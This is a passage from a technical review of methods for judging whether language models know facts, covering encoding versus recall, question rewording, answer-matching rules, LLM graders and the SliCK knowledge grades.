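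Two of the tasks for each fact recreate the context in which it probably appeared during pre-training. In the first, the model continues the original Wikipedia text from just before the answer. When the answer is Bobby Paterson, the text describes the band Love and Money, names the three former members of Friends Again, and stops at "along with bassist". In the second, the model gets the same text with a question at the end. The fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either task.

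Four questions without the Wikipedia text then test whether the model knows the fact. Two are direct and two are reverse. In each pair, one question stays close to the source's wording and the other uses more conversational English. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it succeeds on all four.

For each task, Calderon and colleagues drew eight answers at temperature 1 and used a grader to mark them. The model succeeds if more than half of its answers are correct, leaving out any that the grader marks as neither correct nor incorrect. They tested 13 models this way, with and without thinking (generating intermediate text before answering). They always measured encoding without thinking, because thinking might let a model work out an answer it hasn't stored.

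The table gives the results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts. The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
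| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models have encoded 95 to 98 percent of these facts and that their main difficulty is recall. Without thinking, these models have encoded but fail to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts (the paper's introduction gives 25 to 33). With thinking, the figure falls to 11 or 12 percent. The smallest Gemma model fails to encode most of the facts.

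The difference is clearest for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the encoded facts, 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones counted as known without thinking, a gap of 21.3 points.

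But the combining rules would produce some of this pattern by themselves. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, and as known only if it succeeds on all of the other four. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability 0.6 on all six tasks, so that the Wikipedia text makes no difference. It then gets at least five of eight answers right on any one task 59 percent of the time. The fact is labelled encoded with probability 0.84, known with probability 0.12, and encoded but not known with probability of about 0.73. If the model instead answers correctly with probability 0.9, the fact is labelled known 98 percent of the time. The rules therefore create an apparent recall problem mainly for facts on which the model is unsure.

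The same thing can happen with popularity. If a model succeeds on any one task with probability 0.95 for popular facts and 0.88 for rare ones, and the outcomes are independent, the gap between popular and rare facts is 1 point for encoding and 21 points for knowing. The real outcomes are correlated, so the effect should be smaller, and the popularity gap in recall may well be real. A fairer test would compare results on the same question with and without the Wikipedia text in front of it.

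Calderon and colleagues checked whether their results depend on requiring more than half of the answers to be correct. They repeated the analysis with five other cut-offs, up to 0.99, which requires every marked answer to be correct. The sizes of the groups changed, but the main conclusions held. The strongest models still had nearly all the facts encoded, failures of recall still made up a large share of the errors, and more than 10 percent of the facts were still known only with thinking. However, they didn't vary the two combining rules, and they compared only the sizes of the groups, not which facts were in them.

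### Why reversing the question matters more than rewording it

GPT-5 succeeded on both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded and on both reverse questions for 74 percent. Based on the table, it succeeded on all four for about 65 percent. That figure would be 61 percent if success in the two directions were independent, and 74 percent if they overlapped as much as possible. Knowing that GPT-5 can answer a question in one direction therefore gives only a little information about whether it can answer in the other.

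GPT-5 fails only the reverse questions for about 18 percent of the encoded facts, only the direct questions for 9 percent, and both for 8 percent. Dropping the reverse questions from the rule would raise the share of encoded facts counted as known from 65 to 83 percent, with the same answers and cut-off.

Calderon and colleagues also tested whether wording affects success rates. They compared the source-like and the conversational questions for 13 models, with and without thinking, in both directions and in both open and multiple-choice form. None of the 104 tests was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

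This does not contradict the ParaRel results, because the two measure different things. ParaRel's scores count the facts for which the answer changes. The 104 tests compare overall success rates, which can stay the same while many individual facts switch between success and failure, as in the temperature comparison by Pan and colleagues.

The correction is also strict, because with 104 tests a single difference would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as significant. If the tests treated the two wordings as separate samples and the success rate was around 80 percent, the difference would have to be nearly 5 points. Smaller effects could easily exist in some of the models.

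The questions also differ. WikiProfile has two fluent wordings per direction, both of which had to pass a search for other possible answers, whereas ParaRel has up to 20 patterns that a program fills in. Wording probably has little effect on a strong model's total score when the questions are well written, but the 104 tests can't establish whether it affects the label of a particular fact.

### Verdicts that change when totals don't

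Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, study whether models recognise people, software projects and other named things, and give figures for both totals and single verdicts. They give a model a name with a short description, such as a person's job and field, and ask what it knows. A grader counts the name as recognised if the answer contains at least one specific, correct fact that the model couldn't have guessed or taken from the description.

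In a test of the effect of wording, 36 models were asked about 136 names using four versions of the request, including one that began "Tell me what you know about" and another that began "Briefly describe". The recognition rate was between 50 and 53 percent for all four versions, and wording explained about 0 percent of the variation in the verdicts. Yet any two versions gave the same verdict for only 90 to 91 percent of name-model pairs. The disagreements mostly involved names that a model only just recognised or only just failed to recognise.

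Their figures also limit how much the choice of combining rule could matter here. If the four verdicts on a name split three to one, three of the six pairs disagree, and if they split two to two, four pairs do. An average disagreement of 9 or 10 percent therefore means that the verdicts were split in roughly 14 to 20 percent of cases. An "at least one" rule would count all of these as recognised, and an "every" rule would count them all as unrecognised.

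Li and Shi argue that recognition hardly depends on wording, because a new wording doesn't change what the model has stored. This is convincing for their purpose, which is to rank groups of names, since the order of the groups was almost the same with every wording. They also say that each group's recognition rate moved by at most one or two percentage points, but their results show larger shifts. For example, recognition of gold medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad was 12 percent with one wording and 18 percent with another.

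Their result is less reassuring for labelling single facts. They don't compare the disagreement between versions with the disagreement between two runs of the same version, so some of it may be sampling noise. But agreement on one fixed fact could be lower, because their rule counts both answers even when a model mentions one fact about a person in the first and a different fact in the second.

### Rewording the answers

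Researchers can also reword the answers. They often score multiple-choice tests for pre-trained models by computing the probability the model assigns to the exact words of each option and taking the most probable option as its answer. A model may then get a question wrong only because the correct option uses an unusual phrase.

Janeiro and colleagues studied this with small models that they trained themselves, which gave them unusual control over what the models could learn. They trained one model with a billion parameters on English web text, and another on the same text after a language model had translated it into Spanish and back, which kept much of the information but changed the wording. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the first model scored 72.3 percent and the second 70.0 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, they scored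 44.5 and 40.1 percent.

The ParaEval method adds as many as five rewordings of each option and scores the option by its most probable wording. The gap on ARC-Easy fell from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag, the first model's lead of 4.4 points became a deficit of 1.3. At least part of the original gap must have been due to wording, since it is hard to see why a real difference in knowledge would vanish when the options are rephrased. The two models may still differ in what they know, even though they learned from the same information, because translation loses some of it and one version may be easier to learn from.

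Janeiro and colleagues choose the most probable wording because they want to know whether the model knows the fact in at least one form, not necessarily in every form. Such a rule can mislead, because giving one answer more wordings than the others changes the result regardless of what the model knows. When they reworded only the right option, the accuracy of the smallest English model on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 percent, and when they reworded only the wrong options, it fell by about 12 percent. Rewording all the options doesn't always raise accuracy, and on HellaSwag the first model dropped from 44.5 to 41.5 percent.

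A rule that labels a fact known if the model answers any one of several questions correctly has the same bias. Suppose a model answers "London" to seven questions about where Anne Redpath died and "Edinburgh" to the eighth. The rule labels the fact known, although "London" would also have passed, with seven matching answers instead of one. ParaEval offers only indirect evidence here, because its main tests use probabilities to measure science knowledge and common sense, rather than checking short factual answers that a model generates. But researchers can easily apply the remedy here too, by checking whether any wrong answer does as well as the right one.

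### Failure to know or failure to retrieve

Researchers disagree about whether a model knows a fact when it succeeds with one wording and fails with another, but some of this disagreement is only about terminology. Janeiro and colleagues say that a model knows a fact if one reasonable wording brings it out. Calderon and colleagues would call such a fact encoded at most, and reserve "knows" for success on every question. If GPT-5 can produce a fact after the Wikipedia text but not in answer to a reverse question, it meets the first definition of knowing but not the second, even though both groups can agree on what GPT-5 does.

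The factual question is whether a model that fails to answer still contains the information. Elazar and colleagues took failure with every pattern as evidence that BERT and its relatives hadn't stored a large part of the facts. WikiProfile suggests that this inference is unsafe, at least for recent models, because they produce some facts only when they see the surrounding text. That text doesn't contain the answer, and Calderon and colleagues chose facts that a reader shouldn't be able to guess from it. A model is unlikely to guess a name like Bobby Paterson.

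Their second argument rests on multiple-choice questions, where reverse questions were no harder than direct ones and were easier for nine of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. This evidence is weaker, because the options can give the answer away. In the question about the band that Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, one of the four options is Friends Again, which the question rules out. A model could then pick the correct answer, Love and Money, from the other three with only a vague association between it and Paterson.

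Thinking provides a third argument. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not known without it, and at most 20 percent of those that were not encoded. It also made correct answers more consistent across samples, so it wasn't just producing more varied guesses. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking helps a model find what it has stored. Another explanation is that the encoded facts were already closer to passing. Thinking might also let a model that has stored a link in only one direction solve a reverse question by listing likely bands and recalling the bassist of each. That would explain why GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

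The evidence suggests that the strongest models have stored most of the facts they miss when the Wikipedia text is absent, but fail to retrieve them. The evidence is less clear for reverse questions, because the model may have stored only a link that works in one direction.

The right rule for an interpretability study depends on the experiment. Causal tracing of "The Space Needle is in downtown" follows the path from subject to object, so a model's failure to name the subject when given the object is no reason to exclude the fact. Failure on a slight rewording of the sentence is a better reason, because the model's answer may then depend on the original wording.

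The choice of rule also determines what ends up in the unknown group. Under the strict rule in WikiProfile, 38 percent of the facts count as unknown to GPT-5 when it answers without thinking, but the model has encoded about 88 percent of those. The encoded share of unknown facts is about 64 percent for Gemma3-27B and about 14 percent for Gemma3-1B. If a researcher used this rule to compare known and unknown facts, the unknown group would consist mostly of facts the model hasn't stored for Gemma3-1B, and mostly of facts it has stored but doesn't produce for GPT-5.

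## Rules for deciding whether an answer matches

In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) asked a language model what the Washington Square Arch in New York is made of. The model answered "marble", but the reference answer is "Tuckahoe marble", so a strict matching rule rejects the model's answer and a lenient one accepts it. A labelling rule may combine eight answers or 170, and each one has to be marked as a match or not.

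### Comparing strings

The simplest rule compares only the first token, as Geva and colleagues did when they counted "Wash" as "Washington". It suits causal tracing and attention knockout, which usually measure the probability of that token. But it accepts every answer that starts with the same token, so a model about to write "New Haven" passes when the reference answer is "New York". The rule also rejects correct answers that start differently, such as "17th Amendment" for "Seventeenth Amendment to the United States Constitution".

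Exact match compares the whole answer, so "New Haven" fails. It also rejects "marble" and would reject "Tuckahoe marble" inside a full sentence. Formatting alone can cause a rejection. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), which studies models that look things up, compares a strict string-matching program with two graders on 1,770 outcomes. The graders agreed with the program on 96.6 and 95.9 percent. Most disagreements concerned answers the program couldn't read, for instance because the model had bolded the answer line.

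Exact match seldom accepts a wrong answer, which is why Gekhman and colleagues chose it for their four grades. It can still accept one when two things share a name. If the reference answer is "Springfield", referring to the city in Illinois, then an answer of "Springfield" that refers to the city in Massachusetts would match.

A more tolerant program searches for the reference answer within the first few generated tokens. This allows full sentences, but it also accepts "The Volvo B58 engine is made by BMW" when the reference answer is "Volvo". A short search window can also reject correct answers. When asked who developed the circuit for the Cockcroft–Walton generator, Gemini-3-Pro began "The circuit itself was essentially discovered by" before giving the correct name, Heinrich Greinacher, so a search of the first five tokens would miss it.

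An alias list contains several accepted names for one thing, such as "PSG" and "Paris SG" for Paris Saint-Germain. Matching against the list rejects a correct answer if its wording isn't listed, and few lists would include "approximately 160 million" for sales of 159.2 million iPhones. It can also accept a wrong answer. If "Congo" is listed as an alias for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it is marked correct even when the answer refers to the neighbouring Republic of the Congo.

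Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. If an answer has a words, the reference answer has r, and they share o, then precision is o/a, recall is o/r, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2o / (a + r)

No cut-off on word-level F1 can separate the correct but vague answer "Marble" from the wrong answer "15 September 2007", because both score 0.67. "Marble" scores 2/(1 + 2) against "Tuckahoe marble", and "15 September 2007" scores 4/(3 + 3) against "14 September 2007". Comparing letters instead of words has similar problems. El Hamdani and colleagues give the example of a Paris Métro station whose owner appears in the dataset as "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)". The wrong answer "Paris" is more similar to that string than the correct answer "RATP Group".

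### What an audit of 100 rejected answers can show

Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers from PaLM 2-S that exact match had rejected, 50 greedy and 50 sampled. Ninety were wrong, six were rewordings of the reference answer, two were more general than it, and two were more specific. Exact match had therefore wrongly rejected about 10 percent of them, though with a sample of 100 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent.

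Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that more than half of the answers they examined after string matching had rejected them were equivalent to a reference answer, a much higher share than for PaLM 2-S. One likely reason is that the models they tested gave longer answers, whereas PaLM 2-S had seen four short solved examples before each question.

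The share of rejections that are mistakes also depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose exact match rejects one in ten correct answers. If a model is right half the time, exact match rejects five correct and 50 wrong answers out of every 100, so 9 percent of the rejections are mistakes. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, exact match rejects nine correct and ten wrong answers, so 47 percent are mistakes. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports that string matching gave GPT-4 a score of 61.8 percent on one set of questions, while human judges gave it about 80 percent, so at least about half of the rejected answers must have been correct. An audit of one model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to the share for a stronger model.

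The 10 percent figure also doesn't give the share of Unknown facts that are mislabelled, because the audit counts answers, and a fact is Unknown only if all 170 of its answers are rejected. If the ten correct answers all belonged to facts that had other answers accepted, no Unknown fact would be mislabelled. But if every rejected answer to an Unknown fact had an independent 10 percent chance of being correct, almost every Unknown fact would have at least one correct answer among its 170.

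Mismatches are more likely to cluster, because a model that says "marble" once will tend to say it again. More sampling then helps little. Let c be the probability that an answer is correct and s the probability that a correct answer uses the same name as the reference answer. Exact match accepts an answer with probability

p = c × s

If a sampled answer is correct 90 percent of the time (c = 0.9) and a correct answer is marked as a match 2 percent of the time (s = 0.02), there is about a 5 percent chance that none of 160 sampled answers matches. If s = 0, none ever matches, even though 90 percent of the answers are correct. The solved examples probably reduced this problem for PaLM 2-S, because they came from the same relation and showed the expected level of detail.

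Gekhman and colleagues estimate that at most 3 percent of the Unknown facts are mislabelled, because models they fine-tuned on other facts answered no more than 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions correctly. But they scored those answers by exact match too, so an answer that the model always gives under another name would probably be marked wrong again.

### Allowing only valid names

El Hamdani and colleagues avoid naming mismatches by restricting the model to one fixed name for each candidate answer, based on its Wikipedia title. For each question, a program collects every object of the relation from a knowledge base, such as every material listed for any structure. It arranges their names in a prefix tree, which shows which tokens can follow a given beginning. At each decoding step, the model can only continue one of these names, finish, or start another answer. The program sets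 the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest, as in top-k sampling. The model's parameters stay the same, and exact match can then score the result. With this restriction, the answer about the arch became "Tuckahoe marble".

The table shows the effect on general questions (YAGO-QA) and on a more specialised set (KAMEL). F1 here counts whole answers instead of words because some questions have several correct answers. It is averaged over relations.

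| Model | YAGO-QA, free | YAGO-QA, restricted | KAMEL, free | KAMEL, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.3 | 46.0 | 8.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.9 | 24.3 | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11.5 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 12.6 | 0.1 | 3.4 |

Restricting answers to a list of candidates raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on YAGO-QA by 7.4 points and Phi-3.5-mini's by 8.3. El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that free decoding underestimates what models know. However, the list also rules out wrong answers, so it may give the model hints. When asked for the language of the Indian television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, the model answered "Punjabi" without the restriction and "Hindi", the reference answer, with it. These are different languages, so the restriction changed more than the wording of the answer. Llama-3.2-1B's gain on KAMEL may not reflect any knowledge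 of individual facts, since always giving the most common object for each relation also scores 3.4.

A further experiment replaced the short lists with a single list of 3.6 million entities. Llama-3.1-70B's score on YAGO-QA fell from 46.0 to 35.8, leaving 3.5 points of its 13.7-point gain. Llama-3.1-8B kept 8.3 points of its 12.2-point gain. Much of the larger model's gain therefore came from narrowing the choice to one relation. The longer list removes hints, but it may also lower scores by including more entries that fit a vague answer, such as "marble" itself.

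For relations whose candidate lists were short enough to fit in the prompt, including the list raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 20.8 to 32.5, almost the same as the 33.0 it reached under restricted decoding. But the list also shows the model how to write the names, so this result doesn't settle the matter either. Repeating the test with the subject's name removed from each question would show how high a score the model can get from the list and the relation alone.

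Restricting the model to a list of candidate answers probably both corrects names and gives hints. A correct answer under this restriction shows only that the model ranks the right candidate above the others on the list. This is weak evidence that the fact belongs in the known group for causal tracing, which normally runs the model without such a list.

### How well graders agree with people

A grader can accept "17th Amendment" and still reject "15 September 2007". In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues found that the automated graders of the time often failed to notice invented claims in language models' answers. More recent audits of short answers are more encouraging. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people independently labelled 400 answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects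 for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.97 between the grader and one person, 0.93 between the grader and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. The grader had marked half of the answers correct, so a kappa of 0.93 corresponds to raw agreement of about 96.5 percent.

Other audits give lower figures. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports a grader accuracy of 92 percent on short answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers to legal questions with the relevant documents supplied, the grader and the human raters agreed on 88.3 percent. In almost all the disagreements, the raters accepted an answer that the grader rejected, in some cases because it was correct but not specific enough. The raters accepted 72 percent of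 the answers, and the grader rejected 15 percent of the ones they accepted.

### Partial answers

Some graders have a separate label for answers at a different level of detail from the reference answer. Calderon and colleagues use four labels in their study of which facts models have stored and which they can recall. An answer is correct if it contains the important part of the reference answer and doesn't contradict that answer or the question. It is incorrect if it contradicts either. It is partial if it is more general than the reference answer or leaves out a detail, for example "photographer" when the reference answer is "documentary photographer". The fourth label, other, covers refusals and answers that neither supply nor contradict the reference answer.

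Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as their grader. To check it, they had GPT-5 grade 4,160 of the same responses with the same instructions, and the two models agreed on 98.2 percent. The labels therefore depend little on which of the two models does the grading, but both could make the same mistakes, and the comparison doesn't measure agreement with people. When Calderon and colleagues examined the disagreements by hand, they usually preferred Gemini's label, which isn't surprising, since they had refined the instructions using Gemini.

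This rule excludes partial and other answers, so the correct rate for c correct and i incorrect answers is c / (c + i). The model succeeds if the rate is above one half. In the paper's example, a question receives three correct answers, one incorrect, two partial and two classed as other. The rate is 3/4, so the model succeeds. If all eight answers counted, the rate would be 3/8 and the model would fail. One correct answer and seven refusals would give a rate of 1, so the model would also succeed.

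Most disagreements between the two graders involve a "partial" or "other" label. These disagreements can affect the results when only one grader's label leads to exclusion, although Calderon and colleagues argue that they don't because such answers are excluded. For example, a Gemma model answered "Perimeter Wall" when the correct name of a church's compound wall was "Elephant Wall". Gemini labelled this answer "other", and GPT-5 labelled it "incorrect". If four of eight answers were correct and the rest were labelled like this one, the rate would be 4/4 with Gemini and 4/8 with GPT-5, so the model would succeed only with Gemini as the grader.

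Excluding answers can also leave a question without a correct rate. Calderon and colleagues group the six questions about each fact into three pairs, and drop the fact if neither question in a pair has a rate. This removes 1 to 4 percent of the facts for most models. They also tried giving each partial answer a weight of 0.51, just enough for a question with only partial answers to pass, and describe the differences as negligible. The difference is negligible for GPT-5, where the share of encoded facts rose from 95.3 to 95.7 percent, but for Gemma3-1B the share rose from 14.3 to 21.6 percent.

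Graders and people seem to disagree more about partial answers than about clear successes and failures. *A-TMA* (2026), a study of how AI agents remember long conversations, compared a grader with a person on 100 answers. They agreed on 80 percent of the answers when the labels were correct, partially correct and incorrect, and on 93 percent when correct and partially correct counted as one label.

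### Several correct answers, and refusals

Some questions have several correct answers, each a separate fact. For instance, the YAGO-QA dataset lists four manufacturers for the Delta rocket family. With restricted decoding, the model named only McDonnell Douglas, which is evidence that it knows one of the four facts but doesn't show whether it knows the other three. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this problem by removing questions with several correct answers, which made up about 4 percent of their data.

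A researcher who keeps questions with several correct answers needs separate grader instructions for them. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses one set for single-answer questions and another for multi-answer questions. On single-answer questions, the grader must reject a response that gives a conflicting name alongside the correct one, such as "Edinburgh or London". The grader agreed with one human annotator on 98.0 percent of responses to single-answer questions and 99.3 percent of responses to multi-answer ones. Agreement was lower in *ListQA* (2026), where people judged 3,313 separate items from models' lists. The grader gave the same verdict on 92.8 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.79, higher than the 0.74 for a rule based on word overlap.

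Refusals are a different problem because a model that declines to answer hasn't given a wrong answer. Counting refusals as failures can put a fact in the unknown group just because the model is cautious, but ignoring them can leave very few answers to base the label on. Graders also need clear instructions about what counts as a refusal. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, found that a grader with widely used instructions often marked irrelevant or garbled answers as "not attempted" instead of incorrect. On one model's outputs, the grader agreed with human experts about this distinction in only 75.3 percent of cases. Agreement rose to 97.6 percent after *KoSimpleQA* added three examples of such mistakes to the instructions.

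### Errors in the reference answer

Even a perfect matching rule gives the wrong result if the reference answer is wrong. Many datasets, including the EntityQuestions set that Gekhman and colleagues used, take their facts from the public database Wikidata. El Hamdani and colleagues found that Wikidata lists "independent politician" as the party of some politicians. A model that correctly said such a politician had no party would be marked wrong.

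A reference answer can also be correct for only one of several people or things that share a name. One question in EntityQuestions is what kind of work Bruce Smith does, and the reference answer is "poet", but there are also well-known American football players called Bruce Smith. A model that answered "football player" would be marked wrong, however many times the researcher sampled it.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that graders that rely only on reference answers inherit the gaps in them, and cites evidence that graders without reference answers tend to accept too many wrong ones. Checking the reference answers is more reliable but takes more work. Haas, Yona and colleagues rebuilt a popular set of factual questions as *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), partly because some of the original reference answers were wrong. For part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*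 (2025), three people independently checked each question and its answer.

Faulty questions and references are especially likely to end up in the unknown group, because correct answers to them get marked wrong. Calderon and colleagues had about 2,200 facts after their automatic checks, and manually reviewed the 237 for which four strong models all failed at least one question. They removed 43 of these (18 percent) as low quality. They also checked 50 facts on which three of the four models had failed, and found only three errors.

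## Graded categories from highly known to unknown

After a program marks 170 answers to one question as right or wrong, the researcher has to turn the marks into a label. Gekhman and colleagues do this by sorting facts into four grades, with a procedure they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). A single cut-off on the correct rate would also work, but it would group facts that the model always gets right with facts that barely pass. Other researchers have since adopted SliCK, often with changes that alter what the grades mean.

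### How SliCK assigns a grade

For each fact, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw ten random sets of four solved examples from the fact's own relation, so that a question about someone's occupation follows four other questions about occupations.
2. Put each set in front of the question, which gives ten prompts.
3. For each prompt, decode one greedy answer and sample 16 answers at temperature 0.5 from the 40 most probable tokens.
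4. Mark all 170 answers by exact match.
5. Compute G, the share of the ten greedy answers that are right, and S, the share of the 160 sampled answers that are right. (The paper writes both as P_correct, with T = 0 and T > 0.)
6. Assign the grade from G and S.

The table gives the conditions for each grade and how many of the 81,700 facts in the training split of EntityQuestions fall into it for PaLM 2-S. The last column shows how many facts count as known if the researcher accepts a given grade and every grade above it.

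| Grade | Condition | Facts | Known if the cut falls below this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | G = 1 | 19,528 | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < G < 1 | 20,674 | 49% |
| WeaklyKnown | G = 0 and S > 0 | 13,825 | 66% |
| Unknown | G = 0 and S = 0 | 27,673 | – |

"Who founded Science of Mind?" is HighlyKnown because all ten greedy answers were "Ernest Holmes". The capital of Toledo District is MaybeKnown because the greedy answer changed depending on the solved examples, and Scott McGrew's profession is WeaklyKnown because "journalist" appeared only among the sampled answers. "Where is Benedict located?" is Unknown because the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County.

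Sampled answers count only when every greedy answer is wrong. A fact with one right greedy answer and no right sampled ones is MaybeKnown, while a fact with no right greedy answers and 40 right sampled ones is WeaklyKnown, despite having far more right answers overall. Gekhman and colleagues give priority to greedy answers because they think a model that knows a fact should produce it consistently. The four grades therefore don't form a single scale, because the boundaries between them depend on different properties. HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown differ in whether changing the solved examples can change the greedy answer, while WeaklyKnown and Unknown differ in whether the right answer has a noticeable probability even though the greedy answer is wrong.

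How likely a right answer must be to appear in the samples depends on the temperature. Suppose a single-token right answer has a probability of 5 percent at temperature 1 and the only alternative has 95 percent. A set of 160 samples would almost always include the right answer at that temperature, but would include it only 36 percent of the time at temperature 0.5. Some of the Unknown facts would probably have been WeaklyKnown if Gekhman and colleagues had sampled at a higher temperature.

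### Three ways to cut four grades in two

Many interpretability experiments compare two groups, so a researcher who starts with four grades often has to merge them. If only HighlyKnown facts count as known, the known group contains 24 percent of the training facts, and the model's greedy answer for each was right with all ten sets of examples. Adding MaybeKnown facts raises the share to 49 percent and lowers the requirement to at least one right greedy answer in ten. Adding WeaklyKnown facts as well raises the share to 66 percent and lowers the requirement to at least one right answer in 170, whether greedy or sampled. Gekhman and colleagues use this last division when they need two groups.

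The shares are nearly the same on other relations from the same dataset. On 5,848 test facts from seven relations that Gekhman and colleagues kept out of training, the shares under the three cuts are 25, 51 and 65 percent. The share therefore depends much more on the cut than on which of these two sets of relations is used, although individual relations differ widely.

### Whether the grades predict anything

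Gekhman and colleagues had no list of what PaLM 2-S knows to check the grades against, so they tested whether the grades predict how the model answers after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on 6,142 question-answer pairs and tested it on 10,481 other questions. The two sets shared no subjects or objects. One training set had the natural mix of grades, and four others had a single grade each. They measured accuracy at the epoch with the best development score (early stopping) and again after 50 epochs, when the model had fitted all its training data. The table shows selected accuracies, as percentages of the test facts in each grade.

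| Training set and stopping point | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix, early stopping | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| HighlyKnown only, early stopping | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| MaybeKnown only, early stopping | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| WeaklyKnown only, 50 epochs | 73.5 | 55.8 | 17.2 | 2.2 |
| Unknown only, 50 epochs | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

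Accuracy falls from each grade to the next in all ten combinations of training set and stopping point. Part of this order is expected, because G already measures how often the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. A MaybeKnown fact had between one and nine correct greedy answers out of ten, so an accuracy of 68 percent could mean that fine-tuning changed little.

The gap between WeaklyKnown and Unknown is better evidence. The model's ten greedy answers were all wrong for each fact in both grades, yet after fine-tuning on the natural mix, it was right on 14.1 percent of the WeaklyKnown facts and 1.8 percent of the Unknown ones. The 160 sampled answers must have carried information that the greedy answers lacked. Guessing may explain some of the gap, though, because a lucky guess is more likely, both among the samples and after fine-tuning, if a relation has only a few common answers.

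The estimate that at most 3 percent of Unknown facts are mislabelled is based on the model's low accuracy on them, which never exceeded 3.2 percent. Exact match may hide some labelling mistakes, and the estimate also assumes that fine-tuning would bring out any fact the model had stored. The WeaklyKnown results are evidence against that assumption. PaLM 2-S had answered every one of these questions correctly at least once, but after fine-tuning on the natural mix it failed on 86 percent of them. Failure after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model has no trace of a fact, though it is better evidence that the model won't give the fact as its main answer.

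The results also depend on which facts the model is fine-tuned on. Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts was 98 percent after training on the natural mix, but 56 percent after 50 epochs on Unknown facts alone. The labels and the test questions were the same in both cases. The grades stayed in the same order, but the accuracy figures don't show what share of the facts in each grade the model actually knew before fine-tuning.

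The grades were also useful for describing training data, because they showed differences that a label with only two values would have hidden. Training on MaybeKnown facts instead of HighlyKnown ones raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test facts by about ten points, with almost no loss on HighlyKnown ones. Training for 50 epochs instead of stopping early lowered overall accuracy by 11.7 points when the training facts were Unknown and by 3.8 points when they were WeaklyKnown, but by half a point or less when they were MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown.

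These accuracies also show how each cut affects a comparison of two groups. The percentages below combine the results for the natural mix at early stopping with the number of test facts in each grade.

| Grades counted as known | Accuracy on known facts | Accuracy on unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98% | 27% |
| HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown | 82% | 6% |
| HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown | 64% | 2% |

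With the strict cut, the model almost always answers facts in the known group correctly, but it can also answer many in the unknown group. The loose cut puts many facts in the known group that the model gets wrong. The 66 percent group is a poor choice for an experiment that needs correct answers, since the model gets more than a third of the group's facts wrong even after fine-tuning.

### Comparisons with P(True) and with fewer prompts

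Gekhman and colleagues compared SliCK with P(True), a score that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022 to let a model judge its own answers. To compute it, a researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability of "true". Gekhman and colleagues always proposed the reference answer, and they counted a fact as unknown if its score fell below a threshold. When the threshold put the same share of test facts in the unknown group as SliCK did, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the facts in P(True)'s unknown group than in SliCK's.

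SliCK was therefore better at finding facts that the model would fail to produce. But the comparison favours SliCK, because both SliCK and the test measure whether the model can produce an answer, whereas P(True) measures whether it can recognise one. The prompt for P(True) also contained no solved examples, which a model without instruction training may need. P(True) takes less computation, with one run of the model per fact instead of 170. Gekhman and colleagues call the comparison preliminary and leave a full one to later work.

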